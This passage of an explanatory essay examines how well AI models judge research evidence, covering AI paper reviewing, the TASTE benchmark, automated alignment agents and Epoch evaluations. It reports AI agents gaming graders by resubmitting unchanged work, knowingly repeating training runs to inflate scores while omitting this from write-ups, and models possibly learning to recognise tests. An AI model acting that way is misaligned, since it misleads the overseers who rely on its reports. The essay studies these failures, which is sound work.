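AI reviewers' decisions to accept or reject papers are harder to assess, because human decisions are a poor standard. Kim and colleagues note that in two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, one committee rejected about half the papers that another accepted. Nguyen and colleagues paired papers that did well by measures such as citations and awards with papers that did badly. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the less successful paper in 83% of pairs. The number of comments could help an editor decide which papers need attention first, but it is much too crude to decide a single case, because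 one fatal flaw can matter more than 20 small ones.

In a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, an AI reviewer assessed all 22,977 submissions to the main track. If such a system raised five points per paper and was wrong as often as GPT-5.2 was in the *Nature* study, authors would receive about 16,000 mistaken criticisms. A blind spot in a shared AI reviewer also affects every submission, whereas a human reviewer's affects only the handful of papers they review. An AI review is therefore safer as an addition to a human panel than as a replacement for several of its members.

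Theoretical conclusions need the most caution. Most of these tests involve flaws that a reader can find within the paper, such as a claim that its own table contradicts. But a theory can also be in doubt because of a rival explanation the paper never mentions. A reviewer needs knowledge of the field to notice this, and that is where the scientists found the AI reviewers weakest.

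## What tests on AI safety research show

Few experiments have measured how well models judge evidence in AI safety research. Most existing tests measure a related skill, such as choosing between proposals, raising a score or writing up an experiment. These tests reveal more about how well models judge theoretical claims when they leave more of that judgement to the model.

### Choosing between proposals

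*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests research judgement directly, though on proposals rather than results. It asked models which of two proposed safety projects was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three at a time, in answer to questions that a safety researcher might ask. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each pair's preferences with those of the other pair, which had not taken part in the discussion, to see how much they reflected more than one pair's opinion. Before the discussions, the pairs agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about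 whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

The benchmark keeps only strong-confidence preferences where the scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%, though the scores for the two proposals in a pair may come from different people. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher scored both proposals, agreement is 83%.

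Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest at other work. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the test can't rank the models. The 17-point gap between Fable and the human estimate is harder to attribute to chance.

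Fable was right on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models focus too much on how well each one answers it. If the 74 pairs are among the 92, Fable got only about 4 of the other 18 right, which would fit that explanation.

Scores on paired questions also depend on how the test handles the order of the options. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which has 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, reports that swapping the options changes many models' answers. Each question is therefore asked in both orders and counted as correct only if the model is right both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. TASTE has a second, harder set-up that avoids the problem by having the model score each proposal without seeing the other.

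Judging a proposal partly involves judging evidence. If an experiment would give the same result whether or not a theory is true, it isn't worth running to test that theory, and a good reviewer notices this in advance. But a proposal can also be bad because it is impractical, expensive or about something unimportant. A model could score well on TASTE by spotting impractical plans, or badly by misjudging what matters, and neither would show whether it can interpret a result.

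The answers counted as correct are also only expert preferences, since nobody ran the projects to see which was more useful. If the experts share a mistaken assumption, as Bowkis and colleagues fear researchers will on fuzzy questions, a model that recognizes the mistake scores lower. The filtering makes the labels more trustworthy but excludes the close decisions, where people would most want help.

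### A target that is already measured

Models do far better when somebody else has decided what counts as success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Public benchmarks already existed for each failure.

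Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, wrote a training program, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and then saw how the model scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the distance to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

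The gains extended beyond the scores the agents were trying to raise. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced almost every failure in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of the failures, covering seven in all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods have scores with a random error of 2 points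 (one standard deviation), the top one will look about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of revision and the effect of picking the best score, and say the comparison isn't direct.

Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need much guidance on what to try. But in this set-up an agent rarely has to judge what a result means. It tests whether a method raises certain scores, so it only has to compare the scores and allow for random error. Other people had already defined deception as a model saying, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. They had also chosen the benchmarks that measure it and decided that a higher score is progress. These decisions helped the agents in much the same way that an answer key helped the graders of solar-cell questions, who were nearly always right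 once they had it.

Someone still has to judge what the scores show about deception, and the researchers did most of this themselves when they chose the hidden benchmark and the audits. This judgement matters because when the agents tried to raise the score on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. If a model is trained to score better on one deception benchmark, a higher score there is therefore weak evidence that it deceives less. Improvement on several different measures is better evidence, though Chen and colleagues describe all of them as proxies for how models behave in use. They also didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

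In another of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 training examples, and raised its Petri score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. These scores don't show that most of that training is unnecessary, because Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same audit that measured its success, and the audit covers only ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall.

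The blog version of the study is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The paper's narrower title fits the evidence better, because the agents could only work on failures that can already be measured.

### Collecting evidence for a claim

The research group Arcadia Impact gave agents a task closer to judging a theoretical claim. Its post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects, each with several Claude agents competing for the best score. In one, the agents had to gather evidence that AI safety researchers are adopting Claude's opinions through conversations with it. Another language model graded the resulting essay.

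The agents soon noticed that the grades varied at random and began resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher grade. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. In a second run with a different Claude model, the agents did much the same.

Both runs relied mainly on the share of changes that Claude had written for Inspect, a program for testing AI models. This is relevant to the topic but is weak evidence for or against the claim. Researchers who use Claude to write code would produce a high share whether or not they had adopted its opinions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Finding the same evidence in two independent runs doesn't make it stronger, since both runs probably chose it for the same reasons.

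The task was a poor test of honest judgement because it told the agents which conclusion to argue for. The post acknowledges that this may have encouraged them to misbehave. A project on backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) was more promising. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they designed harder tests and used them to find better methods. They did so again when the researchers repeated the run. At least in this case, the agents could recognise that a measure was no longer informative, and they did their best work once they could no longer raise the score.

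### Interpreting their own experiments

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, tests models on tasks from its own work. Much of that work involves designing experiments on AI models and explaining the results, though it isn't safety research. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research, and they preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a reason not to rely on a model to check its own conclusions.

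In an earlier round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, with about as much background as a new employee would get. The best models were good at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

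The failures don't support that conclusion, because a capable model would also have run out of space. If blanks count as wrong, a model that would otherwise get 80% of the answers right gets only about 62%. Astra assumed that its experiment gave the models a fair chance to answer. Checking that doesn't require deep theory, just looking at why the answers were missing. One example can't show how often models make this mistake, but it is closer to the judgement at issue than anything in TASTE, because Astra had to say what a result meant.

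Models sometimes know that a result is inflated but don't make this clear in their reports. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. Neither achieved more than 15% of the gain from a published method they hadn't seen. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

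Leaving out repeated runs changes what a result shows. Suppose a useful method gives a clear improvement in 80% of runs, and a useless one does so by luck in 5%. A clear improvement in a single run then has a likelihood ratio of 16, or about 12 decibans. If the researcher runs the training 14 times and reports only the best run, a useless method will give at least one clear improvement 51% of the time, and a useful one almost always will. The ratio is then about 2, or 3 decibans. Even a reader with good judgement can't make this correction without knowing about the other 13 runs.

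The alignment agents had the same habit. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a high score. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### A better score on an honesty test

Suppose a developer changes how it trains a model, and the model's score on an honesty benchmark rises from 60% to 75%. The developer asks an AI assistant whether this is evidence that the model is honest.

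The assistant first has to check that the rise in the score is real, by asking about random error, repeated attempts and any change in the set-up, and then work out what the benchmark measures. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia is lying only if it believes that is false. If the benchmark just counts false statements, the score will rise when the model learns more facts. A better benchmark compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to the same question under some pressure to lie. But the neutral answer is only a proxy for what the model believes, and a model that gives the same false answer both times will pass. Baig and colleagues point out that detecting deception depends on accurately attributing beliefs and intentions to models, which is difficult.

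The model may also have become better at recognising tests, in which case it could score higher on the benchmark while lying to ordinary users as often as before. In their work with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. An assistant would need to think of checking for this awareness without anyone suggesting it.

These possibilities affect the weight of the evidence more than the score itself does. With invented numbers, suppose a rise this large is 80% likely if the model has become more honest, and 10% likely if nothing relevant has changed. An assistant that considers only those two cases gets a likelihood ratio of 8 and moves from 50% to 89%. Now suppose that if the model isn't more honest, there is a 30% chance that it has learned to recognise tests, a 20% chance that it just knows more, and a 50% chance that nothing relevant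 has changed. If the first two would produce the rise 80% and 70% of the time, then

P(rise | not more honest) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.43.

The ratio falls to about 1.9, and the right answer is 65%. The result still weakly supports the claim that the model has become more honest. It is even weaker evidence about whether the model *is* honest, since the model still fails a quarter of the benchmark.

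The table lists each thing the assistant has to establish and whether anyone has tested models on it. In some experiments, the researchers did a step themselves, so the results don't show whether a model would have done it.

| What the assistant must establish | Do current tests cover it? |
|---|---|
| The rise is larger than chance and repeated attempts would explain | Partly. Agents often recognise the problem but don't always report it |
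| The set-up was fair and worked properly | Partly. Epoch's tasks include it, and AI reviewers find some such flaws in papers |
| The model did not train on the benchmark or a copy of it | Partly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a model checked the code for this under explicit rules |
| The benchmark measures lying and not ignorance | No |
| The model did not just recognise the test | No. Researchers controlled for it in some experiments |
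| The improvement extends to other situations | No. Researchers measured it, but did not ask models to judge it |
| The rise would be less likely if the model were no more honest | Only in other fields, such as the biology tests by Igoe and colleagues |
| The result adds to earlier evidence and doesn't share its flaws | No |
| The conclusion is no broader than the evidence | Partly, through papers with planted overclaims |

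Current tests give the least coverage to the steps that connect the score to honesty. Researchers could test some of these steps by building cases with known answers. They could train one model to resist pressure to lie, a second to recognise the benchmark and a third to know more facts, until all three scores had risen by the same amount. An assistant would see the scores, choose further experiments and then give a probability that each model had become more honest. The researchers would need to confirm that each kind of training had worked as intended, which also requires a judgement about proxies. The test would cover only explanations that somebody had already thought of.
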